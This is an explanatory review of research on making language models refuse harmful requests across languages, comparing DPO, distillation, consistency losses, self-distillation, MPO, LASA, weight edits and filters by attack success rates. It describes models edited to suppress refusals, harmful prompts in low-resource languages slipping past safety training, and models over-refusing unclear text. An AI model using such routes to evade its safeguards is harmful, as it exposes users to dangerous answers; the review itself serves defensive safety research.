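The team used two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), that other developers had edited to suppress the internal activity that accompanies a refusal. On the RefusEU test prompts, the edited 8B model had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 59.4%, compared with 10.3% for the ordinary version. The edited 70B model had an average ASR of 67.9%, compared with 3.0% for the ordinary version.

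The team retrained the models with DPO on RefusEU's pairs of refusals and compliant answers. It trained the 8B model on each of the 12 languages alone, using 2,889 pairs per language, and trained both model sizes on four mixtures of languages. It tested every version on 1,400 new prompts per language. With that many prompts, an ASR of 10% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. This doesn't include variation between training runs, and the team ran each kind of training only once.

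### One training language at a time

All 12 single-language runs made the 8B model safer in all 12 languages. The ASR fell from 59.4% to an average of 3.2% in the training language and 10.3% in the other eleven, so the drop in the unseen languages was about 87% as large. The table summarises the 144 combinations of training and test language.

| Language | ASR before retraining | Trained and tested in this language | Trained in it, tested in the other 11 (average) | Tested in it, trained in one of the other 11 (average) |
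|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| German | 26.2% | 1.2% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| Italian | 64.3% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| French | 49.7% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| Spanish | 73.5% | 0.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 70.2% | 4.9% | 12.1% | 7.0% |
| Polish | 79.0% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 9.9% |
| Czech | 58.8% | 1.2% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 5.0% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 1.6% | 11.6% | 9.9% |
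| Lithuanian | 41.9% | 5.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 8.1% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

Training in English worked best, with an ASR of 0.94% in English and an average of 2.67% in the other eleven languages. Training in Latvian worked worst, with an ASR of 8.07% in Latvian and an average of 21.99% in the others. The model gave unsafe answers to 35.0% of English prompts after training in Latvian, but to only 6.2% of Latvian prompts after training in English.

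In seven of the eleven other languages, training in English led to a lower ASR than training in the language itself. In Portuguese, for example, the ASR was 0.4% after training in English and 4.9% after training in Portuguese. These results suggest that a developer who could write only 2,889 pairs would usually have protected users of another language better by writing them in English.

Krasnodębska's team observes that the least represented languages do worst both as training languages and as test languages. That is true of Lithuanian and Latvian, but not of low-resource languages in general. Training in Polish or Czech carried over better than training in Italian or Portuguese. Without English, the average attack success rate after training was about 11% in both directions, from high-resource to low-resource languages and the reverse. The overall asymmetry between the two groups therefore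 comes from English.

The effect of relatedness is harder to judge from the raw figures, because some languages are poor sources or hard tests whatever they are paired with. For example, Lithuanian training left an ASR of 13.8% in Latvian, which is above the 10.3% average for all pairs but well below what the two languages' separate results would predict. On average, ASR was 5.7 points above the overall figure after Lithuanian training and 7.3 points above it when Latvian was the test language. Adding both differences to 10.3% gives an expected ASR of about 23%.

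By the same calculation, training also carried over better than expected between other closely related languages. After training in Portuguese, the ASR in Spanish was 2.1% (expected 10.2%). After training in Czech, it was 6.1% in Slovak (expected 9.7%) and 3.9% in Polish (expected 8.6%). Training in Polish gave almost no extra benefit in Czech. French and Italian are an exception. French was the second-best training language overall, but training in it left an ASR of 13.4% in Italian (expected 3.8%). One training run per language is too few to tell whether this is due to the two languages or to chance.

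### Is English enough?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone does not ensure safety in other languages. They base this mainly on results from the four mixtures, shown below as average ASRs across the six high-resource languages and across the six low-resource languages.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
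|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The 70B results support the conclusion. The model trained on English alone had an ASR of 9.06% in the six low-resource languages, compared with 0.77% for the model trained on the full mixture. The difference was largest in Slovenian (19.80% versus 1.47%) and Slovak (13.54% versus 0.71%). The English-only model was also less safe in these languages than the ordinary 70B model, which had an ASR of 4.4%.

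The 8B results do not support it. Training on English alone gave an ASR of 3.29% in the low-resource languages, against 5.98% for the full mixture. The full mixture also had the highest overall average ASR of the four (3.5%). The paper's text and a summary by NASK, the Warsaw research institute where two of the three authors work, describe the full mixture as the best for both sizes, but the paper's figures contradict this for 8B. The English-only 8B model also did better on RTP-LX, the outside benchmark of toxic language, with an average ASR of 1.0% against 2.2% for the full-mixture model.

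The full mixture has twelve times as much data as the English set, which could explain some of the 70B model's improvement in Slovenian, but probably not all of it. Going from English to six high-resource languages multiplied the data by six and cut the Slovenian ASR from 19.8% to 11.1%. Going from six languages to twelve only doubled the data, but cut the ASR to 1.5%. This suggests that training in Slovenian and related languages helps apart from the added data. A direct test would be to train on 2,889 pairs spread over all 12 languages, or on 34,668 pairs in English.

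The difference between the 8B and 70B models may not be due to size, because the two starting models are separate community releases and may differ in other ways.

### Safe answers in the wrong language

As a side effect of English-only training, the 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell from 74% to 23% in Slovak, 82% to 41% in Czech, 87% to 44% in Slovenian and 88% to 45% in German. Multilingual training did not prevent this. With the full mixture, the share fell from 98% to 22% in French, even though the training data included French. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language.

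Researchers call this failure language confusion. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as especially common in models trained mainly on English. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) found that models most often switch to English, and that fine-tuning mostly on English examples worsens the problem. It also reported more confusion after preference tuning, which includes DPO.

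In the RefusEU tests, a refusal in English counts as safe whatever the language of the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the ordinary models tested, nearly always refused with the same English sentence. That sentence is no use to someone who reads only Slovak, and a person who writes about self-harm needs a reply they can understand.

Language confusion may also explain why some training languages seemed to transfer better than others. The next table gives the 8B model's average results across the six low-resource languages after training in each high-resource language.

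| Training language | Answers in the user's language | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| German | 13% | 7.7% |
| French | 16% | 3.5% |
| Spanish | 44% | 11.8% |
| English | 49% | 3.3% |
| Portuguese | 77% | 16.9% |
| Italian | 83% | 14.5% |

Apart from English, the training languages after which the model answered Polish or Latvian prompts in the same language also left it less safe on those prompts. French and German may look like better training languages than Italian and Portuguese only because the model switched language and then refused. The published figures don't show which language it switched to. If it was usually English, switching would help only where training had made the model safe in English. The results of Lithuanian training fit this idea. The model then answered in the user's language only about 7% of the time in the other five low-resource languages, yet its ASR averaged 15.6% in those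 languages and was still 26.6% in English.

The same mechanism could explain the difference between the two model sizes. The 8B model, trained in English, may have seemed safe in Slovak because it replied in English, where its refusals were reliable. The 70B model replied in Slovak, so it had to refuse in Slovak. Six training languages and two model sizes are too few to establish this, but calculating the ASR separately for answers in Slovak and in other languages could test it.

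English-only training also seems to have damaged the 8B model's ordinary writing. On a scale of 1 to 5, a judge scored how well the model did a small set of harmless tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence. In the low-resource languages, the average was 2.05 before retraining, 1.14 after English-only training, and 1.71 after training on the full mixture. Scores on the multiple-choice exam Global MMLU hardly changed, probably because choosing an option requires no writing in Slovak. Over-refusal may have contributed to the low task scores, since every training prompt called for a refusal. The study can't rule this out because it didn't use harmless prompts that look harmful.

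### How much did the earlier training leave behind?

Editing a model to suppress its refusals doesn't return it to its state before safety training. Whatever else it learned about harmful requests, in any language, may remain. If so, DPO in English could be reactivating old multilingual safety training, which would make transfer look easier than it is for a model learning to refuse for the first time.

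Some evidence suggests that the removal was incomplete. After its refusals were supposedly removed, the 8B model gave unsafe answers to only 26% of German prompts, compared with 79% of Polish ones. RefusEU's rejected answers came from the edited 70B model, and a reviewer who read 100 of them in each language judged 96 of the Polish answers dangerous but only 57 of the German ones. The 70B model, too, had its lowest ASR in German.

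Earlier safety training can't easily explain the whole effect, though. The ordinary 8B model had an ASR of 34.6% in Latvian. If English DPO had only restored the earlier refusals, the Latvian ASR should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 6.2%. Part of the fall may be due to answers in the wrong language, since only half were in Latvian. At 70B, where the model stayed in the user's language, English-only training didn't even restore the earlier level of safety in most low-resource languages. A cleaner experiment would start with a model that had only been pretrained.

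### Evidence from other languages and teams

The RefusEU languages are all European and use the Latin alphabet. Neuwinger and colleagues used MultiJail to test a public 8B model trained on RefusEU. Eight of MultiJail's nine non-English languages, including Chinese, Thai and Swahili, were absent from RefusEU. The model's average attack success rate in those nine languages was below 0.05%, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B it was trained from. This looks like transfer across alphabets and language families, although the original rate left little room for improvement, and a model that refused nearly everything would get the same result. Neuwinger's team did not report how often this model refused harmless requests.

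In their own training experiments, the average attack success rate (ASR) of Apertus, an open Swiss model, fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in the 16 unseen languages. But it fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. The training data included Swahili, a Bantu language like Zulu, but that was not enough to produce a large drop in Zulu. Llama 3.1 8B's ASR in Zulu fell from 26.9% to 6.4%, so the difficulty depends on the model as well as the language.

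Safety training in English may not carry over even to a high-resource language such as Italian. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, fine-tuned small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families on safety examples, either in English only or in both English and Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to make a model safer in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian examples did not reliably fix this, as the bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. Changing the instructions in the prompt was generally effective.

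This partly agrees with the RefusEU matrix, in which the 8B model was safer in Italian after training in English (2.9%) than after training in Italian (4.7%). In both studies, adding or substituting examples in the user's language did not reliably help. Wu and Brandao used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while Krasnodębska's team used DPO. This difference may explain why English training was less dependable in the Italian study.

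### When copied refusals made models less safe

Every RefusEU run made the model safer in at least the training language. Distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher", can fail to do even that. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the item response model) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned three small open models on those answers and tested them on MultiJail. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the MultiJail prompts, but fine-tuning brought none of the students closer to that rate.

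| Student model | Unsafe answers before | After imitating all answers | After imitating simple refusals only | Maths accuracy before | Maths accuracy after all answers | Maths accuracy after simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 61% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92% | 87% | 88% |

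Gemma's rise of 16.6 points was the largest. The team repeated the training several times, and Gemma and Qwen became less safe in every run. Llama's results fell on both sides of its starting rate, from 11.7% to 13.9%, so its apparent loss of safety is probably noise. Three larger models also gave more unsafe answers after distillation, with increases of 0.9 points for Qwen3 14B, 6.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 8.4 for Llama 2 13B.

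The safety training also failed in the languages it used, so this wasn't mainly a failure of transfer. The published averages imply that Gemma's rate of unsafe answers in English, one of the training languages, rose from about 3% to about 17%.

The paper uses Swahili and Javanese to test unseen languages, but Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai were also missing from the training. In Swahili and Javanese, Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell by about 3 percentage points, and in Javanese its invalid answers halved while its safe answers became more common. Qwen also gave fewer invalid answers, but more unsafe ones. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid, so its unsafe answers increased partly because it became able to write harmful answers that a reader could understand.

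The team proposes three causes for the overall failure. One is that o1-mini, the teacher, often discussed sensitive subjects instead of simply refusing. A judge classed 57% of its answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject at length. For example, when asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, o1-mini condemned his rule but also discussed motorways and unemployment. A student that imitates such answers may learn to engage with dangerous requests without learning where the teacher would stop.

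Another proposed cause is that distillation magnifies the teacher's weaknesses, so a few unsafe behaviours in o1-mini become common in the student. The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning, including the student's original safety training. The team considers forgetting the most important of the three and cites the students' lower maths scores as evidence.

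Their follow-up experiment favours the explanation based on the answers. When the students were trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, and Gemma's loss of safety shrank by more than half. The students' maths scores stayed low, so whatever damaged their maths was not enough to make them unsafe. However, the experiment can't show that boundary answers caused the loss of safety, because keeping only simple refusals also excluded the remaining 10% of o1-mini's answers, which included any that complied with a harmful request. Removing those could also have helped.

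The problem probably lies in the answers or the training settings rather than in the XSafety prompts. Qin and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on XSafety prompts, in only four languages, and its attack success rate on MultiJail fell sharply, even with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's safety when the data has nothing to do with safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples translated into nine languages. They then gave each model 440 harmful prompts in English and in its training language. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before, while training in English hardly changed its answers to English prompts. Llama 3.2 3B became less safe in English after training in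 any of the nine languages, but it became less safe in the training language in only about half of the cases.

A before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the refusals from the effect of any fine-tuning in that language. Researchers could separate the two by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same number of harmless examples in the same languages and comparing the copies. This would show how much of Gemma's 16.6-point rise came from o1-mini's answers rather than from fine-tuning alone.

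## Which methods improve safety in languages left out of training?

Safety training in English often makes a model safer in Italian or Korean, but can leave it unsafe in Swahili. Writing example refusals in every language with this problem would be slow and expensive. Many models already refuse fairly reliably in English, so researchers have developed methods that try to extend this behaviour to other languages with little or no extra data in those languages.

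### Making translations look alike inside the model

A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and transforms them in one layer after another until it can predict an answer. If a harmful request in Swahili produced the same vector as its English translation, a model that had learned to refuse the English request should refuse the Swahili one too. Bu and colleagues train models towards this with a consistency loss, which they add to ordinary safety training. (A loss is a number that the training algorithm tries to reduce.)

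The method has four steps for each training prompt:

1. Translate the English prompt into the other training languages and run every version through the model.
2. Take the vector at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each version, multiply it by a small matrix that adapts during training, and scale the result to a length of 1.
3. Put these vectors side by side as the columns of a new matrix.
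4. Calculate the new matrix's singular values, and adjust the model so that the largest one dominates.

The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly its columns extend along each of several perpendicular directions. The largest one belongs to the direction the columns have most in common. With ten columns of length 1, one for each language, the squares of the singular values always add up to 10. If all ten columns point the same way, the largest singular value is √10, about 3.16, and the others are zero. If the columns are all at right angles to one another, all ten singular values are 1.

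The consistency loss for one prompt is

−log [exp(σ₁ ÷ τ) ÷ (exp(σ₁ ÷ τ) + exp(σ₂ ÷ τ) + … + exp(σ₁₀ ÷ τ))],

where σ₁ is the largest singular value, σ₂ to σ₁₀ are the others, and τ is a fixed setting. When the vectors line up, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. When they are at right angles, the fraction is 1/10 and the loss is about 2.3. The algorithm minimises

total loss = ordinary safety loss + λ × consistency loss,

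where λ sets how much the consistency loss counts. The ordinary safety loss uses only English prompts and English answers, so a developer has to translate the prompts but not the refusals.

The main experiment used DPO's loss as the ordinary loss. The table shows the share of safe answers from Qwen2.5-7B on held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, for English and the five languages in which the model was initially least safe.

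| Language | Before training | DPO in English | DPO with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 92.8% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 91.1% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| Average of all ten languages | 59.55% | 66.44% | 95.94% |

DPO alone improved safety little in Swahili or Kurdish, while the consistency loss brought both close to the English level. The results were similar for smaller versions of the model. The version with 1.5 billion parameters had an average safety rate of 50.2% before training, 66.5% after DPO and 94.1% with the consistency loss.

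However, the training included prompts in all ten of these languages, so the table shows that the method doesn't need refusals in Swahili, but not whether it would work without Swahili prompts. The evidence on unseen languages comes from MultiJail. In its five unseen languages, Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate (ASR) was 3.62% after DPO and 0.51% with the consistency loss. In Javanese, the only low-resource language of the five, the model gave 32 unsafe answers to the 315 prompts before training, 13 after DPO and 1 with the consistency loss. The improvement is clear, but the model was already fairly safe in all five languages before training. Bu's team did not test an unseen language as difficult for the model as Swahili or Kurdish.

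It is also unclear how well the trained model understands the prompts it refuses. In one experiment, the team damaged 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short or inserting stray characters and unrelated text. The average safety rate was 96.6%, slightly higher than with clean translations. The team interprets this as evidence that the method is robust to poor translation, but it could also mean that the model had learned to refuse any text that was hard to read.

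The printed examples make this second explanation plausible. When asked a harmful question in Swahili, the trained model replied in English that the question seemed to be in Swahili and asked the user to rephrase it. It also used English to answer a Bengali question about a biological weapon, and failed to recognise the Bengali word for gloves. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the model often switches to English in low-resource languages, and that it refuses partly because it understands them poorly. A judge will rightly rate such answers as safe, but a Swahili speaker with a harmless question might get the same reply. The team did not test the model on harmless requests that look harmful.

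### Safety against general ability, layer by layer

Making a model's internal representations of different languages more similar can damage its knowledge of each language. Bu's team checked for this with MMMLU-lite, a multiple-choice exam in 14 languages. In the main experiment, which applied the consistency loss to the model's last layer, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 55.2% to 52.7%. Gemma 2's score rose from 49.3% to 54.6%, so the effect depends on the model.

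The team then applied the loss to different layers of Qwen2.5-7B, one at a time. The safety rate rose with depth and was highest near the last layer. Applying the loss somewhat past the middle improved the exam score, but applying it to the last layer lowered the score. Scores on the English version of the exam barely changed at any depth. The team thinks the middle layers mostly represent meaning, while the last layers prepare words in a particular language, so forcing languages together in those last layers disrupts the writing.

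Using a stricter loss that directly pushes every pair of vectors together had a similar effect. It raised the average safety rate from 95.9% to 98.1% but lowered the exam score from 52.7% to 45.9%. Safety peaked when the weight λ was about 0.8, whereas values between 0.2 and 0.4 left the exam score higher than before training. A developer whose users mostly ask ordinary questions might therefore choose a middle layer or a small λ and accept a smaller safety gain.

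### Using the model's own English reasoning as a teacher

The consistency loss still needs good English refusals for its DPO part, but multilingual self-distillation, a method from Qin and colleagues, needs no ready-made answers. It uses two copies of one model. The student copy receives only a harmful prompt in the target language, such as Bengali. The teacher copy receives the same prompt, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.

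Even without training, this extra information lowered Llama 3 8B's average ASR across MultiJail's ten languages from 21.2% to 3.8%. The model could evidently recognise most of the requests as harmful, but often failed to do so from the Bengali or Swahili text alone. Users won't supply an English translation and a reminder to think in English, so the training aims to make the student behave like the teacher without them.

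A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. For each answer, the training minimises the average over all its tokens of

w × D(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities).

D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

D = sum over possible next tokens of student's probability × log (student's probability ÷ teacher's probability).

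This measure is zero when the two copies agree exactly. It is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher considers very unlikely, such as the start of a set of instructions where the teacher would refuse. The algorithm changes only the student. Letting the teacher gradually follow the student made the results unstable. At the fastest rate tested, Qwen3-8B's ASR rose from 21.7% to 35.5%.

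The weight w makes some tokens count more than others:

w = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token).

Suppose the teacher's certainty is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.2, w is 0.72. If the student gives it 0.95, w is 0.045, because there is little left to correct. The method then rescales the weights to average 1 over the answer. The weights help, but most of the gain doesn't depend on them. Llama 3's average ASR on MultiJail was 3.3% after training without the weights and 2.0% with them.

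The algorithm compares the two copies on answers written by either the student (the on-policy version) or the teacher (the off-policy version). The on-policy version is closer to actual use, because the student learns to recover from its own mistakes.

### Self-distillation in six unseen languages

Qin's team trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, so six of MultiJail's languages were unseen. The table compares the on-policy method with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safe answers that GPT-4o wrote in the same four languages. The attack success rate (ASR) counts invalid answers as failures.

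| Unseen language | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3, SFT | Llama 3, self-distillation | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3, SFT | Qwen3, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Vietnamese | 13.7% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Korean | 17.5% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 13.3% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Thai | 10.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Javanese | 39.4% | 6.3% | 5.1% | 19.7% | 35.9% | 16.8% |
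| Swahili | 69.5% | 50.8% | 4.1% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 67.6% |

Self-distillation's most striking result was for Llama 3 in Swahili, where the attack success rate fell from 69.52% to 4.13%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well in four of the other five languages and slightly better in Thai. But it severely damaged the model's general ability, while self-distillation left its average exam score unchanged.

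An average can hide a failure in one language. SFT lowered Qwen3-8B's average ASR over all ten languages from 21.68% to 17.08%, but its ASR in Javanese rose from 19.68% to 35.87%. Some of that rise may come from nonsensical answers rather than harmful ones. On translated PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the same training slightly lowered the Javanese ASR, from 18.0% to 16.6%. Self-distillation also had uneven results in Javanese, lowering the ASR by only 3 points on MultiJail but from 18.0% to 3.2% on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The ASR remained high in Swahili, mostly because of invalid answers.

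A further measurement suggests that the method also affected languages left out of training. Qin and colleagues calculated the distance between the student's and teacher's probabilities before and after training. For Llama 3, the distance shrank by 34% in the four seen languages and by 30% in the six unseen ones. For Qwen3, it shrank by 39% and 33%.

### Why ready-made refusals made a worse teacher

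Earlier self-distillation methods gave the teacher the correct answer. Qin's team tried this by showing the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English prompt and the instruction. The next table compares several kinds of teacher for Llama 3 by average ASR on MultiJail and average score on MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages.

| What the teacher saw besides the prompt | ASR | Exam score |
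|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.21% | 48.17% |
| A ready-made refusal | 11.55% | 18.58% |
| The English prompt only | 6.98% | 30.31% |
| The instruction to reason in English only | 8.00% | 34.56% |
| The English prompt and the instruction | 2.03% | 48.16% |

The teacher that saw ready-made refusals produced the least safe student and cut its exam score from 48.17% to 18.58%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The team suggests that the student learned a shortcut. A teacher that can see the refusal doesn't have to assess the request, so the student learns to refuse without learning when refusal is appropriate. The English prompt or the instruction alone also lowered the exam score, though by less, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

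The damage was also specific to Llama 3. Qwen3-8B's exam score rose slightly after training with ready-made refusals, from 64.6% to 66.7%, although its ASR was higher than with the full method (11.7% against 10.0%).

Self-distillation takes longer than DPO because the model has to write answers during training. On a single graphics processor, one pass through the data for Llama 3 took 2.1 hours with self-distillation and 1.35 hours with DPO. When each method was limited to 30 minutes of training, self-distillation still gave Llama 3 the lowest average ASR, at 2.7%, compared with 11.1% for DPO and 12.3% for SFT.

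The method can only pass on safety that the model already has. If the model gives harmful answers in English, the student will learn to imitate those answers. The teacher can also use a language other than English. Qwen3's ASR fell to 11.8% with a Chinese-language teacher and to 10.0% with an English-language one. The training prompts also need accurate translations, or the teacher and student will receive different requests.

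### Matching the English preference for safe answers

An older method works with pairs of answers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − average log-probability per token of the unsafe answer.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.05 in Swahili and 0.04 in Bengali. In English, tokens in the safe answer were therefore about 4.9 times as probable as tokens in the unsafe answer, on a geometric average, compared with only about 1.05 times in Swahili. ASR on the same prompts was 9% in English, 57% in Swahili and 55% in Bengali. The two measures don't match perfectly, since Chinese and Korean had similar gaps (0.36 and 0.29) but very different ASRs (22% and 50%).

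MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimisation, trains the model to reproduce the English gap in other languages. For each prompt it minimises

(β × reward gap in the other language − reward gap in English)²,

where β is a fixed scaling factor. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the English gap, so the target stays put during training. A second term penalises changes to the model's internal vectors for English prompts, to protect its English ability. DPO sets no such target for each prompt. Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes DPO more sensitive to bad translations, because it treats a garbled answer as just as good a guide as a fluent one.

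The MPO study translated 100 English preference pairs into six languages, for a total of 700 pairs including the originals. On MultiJail, MPO lowered Llama 3.1's average attack success rate over six languages from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO lowered it to 14.7%. In Swahili, DPO barely changed the rate (37.8% before and 37.1% after), while MPO lowered it to 10.8%.

Using the Bengali gap as the target instead of the English one raised the average attack success rate to 58.2%, because the model was learning to copy a weak preference. Using a single fixed number for every prompt also worked less well than using each prompt's own English gap, even when that number was the average English gap.

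All six test languages were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to unseen languages. Evidence about that comes from later papers that used MPO as a comparison. In Qin and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3, MPO reduced the ASR in unseen Swahili from 69.5% to 14.9% and in unseen Javanese from 39.4% to 22.2%, but the ASR in unseen Thai rose from 10.8% to 14.9%. MPO therefore seems to transfer somewhat, but less reliably than its results in seen languages might suggest.

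### A harm detector in the middle of the model

If the middle layers mostly represent meaning, that may be the best place to recognise a harmful request. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, built a method on this idea. LASA stands for language-agnostic semantic alignment, and it has three stages:

1. Find the layer where a prompt's vector depends most on its meaning and least on its language. The researchers run the same prompts through the model in several languages, and measure at each layer how tightly the vectors group by prompt and how tightly they group by language. They choose the layer where the first measure exceeds the second by the most.
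2. Train a small classifier on the vectors from that layer to label each prompt as harmful or benign, without changing the model.
3. Train the model to write answers that take the classifier's verdict into account. If the verdict is "harmful", the system inserts a short note telling the model to refuse in the user's language.

The chosen layer was the 14th of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and the 19th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama 3.1, the average ASR over two test sets was 2.8% with the classifier on the chosen layer and 8.0% with it on the last layer.

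Yang and colleagues trained only on English, Chinese and Korean, so Swahili and Bengali were unseen. They tested the models on MultiJail and translated HarmBench prompts.

| Model and test | Swahili, before | Swahili, LASA | Bengali, before | Bengali, LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 46% | 8% | 39% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 58% | 16% | 65% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | 56% | 13% | 27% | 5% |
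| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 86% | 25% | 52% | 16% |

These are large gains in languages that the safety training left out. For comparison, six kinds of ordinary or multilingual training left Qwen2.5-7B's Swahili ASR on MultiJail between 44% and 57%. But LASA, unlike those methods, keeps the classifier running when the model is in use, which may explain part of its advantage. A fairer comparison would give the DPO model a harm classifier too.

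The Swahili figures are also the least certain. People checked 20 of the judge's labels in each language and found 95% to 100% of them correct in nine languages, but only 80% in Swahili. The judge had to label every answer safe or unsafe, so nonsense could have ended up under either label. The rates are also nearly all whole percentages, which suggests that each language was tested with about 100 prompts. With 100 prompts, a rate of 8% has a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%.

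The classifier can't recognise harm in a language the model doesn't understand. Across the Qwen2.5 models, its accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a Swahili exam, then levelled off. LASA also did worse than ORPO, a simpler training method, on a set of prompts that conveyed a harmful meaning only indirectly, with an ASR of 11% compared with 4%. Scores on general tests stayed about the same or rose slightly, but the team did not report how often the classifier flagged harmless requests that look harmful.

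### Editing a small set of weights

The previous methods all train a model over many steps. Liang and colleagues instead calculate a single change to the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. They first look for "safety neurons", which respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then record how these neurons respond to harmful English prompts, and look for a small change to the neurons' weights that would produce similar activity for the same prompts in another language.

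Call the change ΔW. The method minimises the sum of three terms:

‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖².

X_harmful and X_harmless hold the inputs to the neurons for harmful and harmless prompts in the other language. D is the difference between the target activity, which is based on English, and the activity the current weights produce. The first term is small when the change closes this difference. The second is small when the change has little effect on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the change itself small. The constants γ and λ set the balance between the terms.

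The method also restricts ΔW to a low rank, so it can alter the neurons' behaviour in only a few independent ways. Without this limit, a change based on few example prompts could fit the quirks of those examples instead of a general pattern. A formula gives the best solution directly, so the model needs no training runs.

In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, Liang and colleagues report substantially lower attack success rates in low-resource languages, with little effect on reasoning ability. They calculated ΔW from all eight test languages, so they have no result for an unseen one. They could get one with little extra work by calculating ΔW from seven languages and testing it in the eighth.

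PolyRefuse, another method that requires no training, adjusts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with refusal while the model is running. In Qin's comparison, it brought no improvement on MultiJail. Llama 3's average attack success rate was 21.2% without it and 22.4% with it.

### Filters outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate safety filter that reads each prompt and blocks those it classifies as harmful. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, and changing the filter can't harm the model's ability in Swahili or mathematics.

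CREST is a filter designed to cover languages absent from its training. Its developers grouped languages into clusters and trained a classifier on representative languages from the clusters. To judge prompts in the remaining languages, the classifier relies on those languages' similarity to the ones it was trained on. This takes far less data than training on every language, but it depends on grouping similar languages together, since a language that has little in common with its representative would gain little from the training.

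Another approach is a filter that compares prompts with a fixed codebook of harmful requests in English. A multilingual encoder, a model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, converts both the codebook entries and the user's prompt into vectors. If the prompt lies close enough to an entry, the filter blocks it. The filter needs no examples in the user's language, but it weakens in any language when harmful requests differ from those in the codebook. Adding entries would help with known gaps, but a fixed list can't cover every way of causing harm.

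A filter can check the answer instead of the prompt. Qin and colleagues tested Self-Defense, which asks the model to judge whether its own answer is harmful. With Llama 3, the ASR fell from 69.5% to 14.3% in Swahili but rose from 10.8% to 42.5% in Thai and from 2.5% to 14.6% in English. The check isn't an independent safeguard, because it relies on the same model whose judgement is in doubt.

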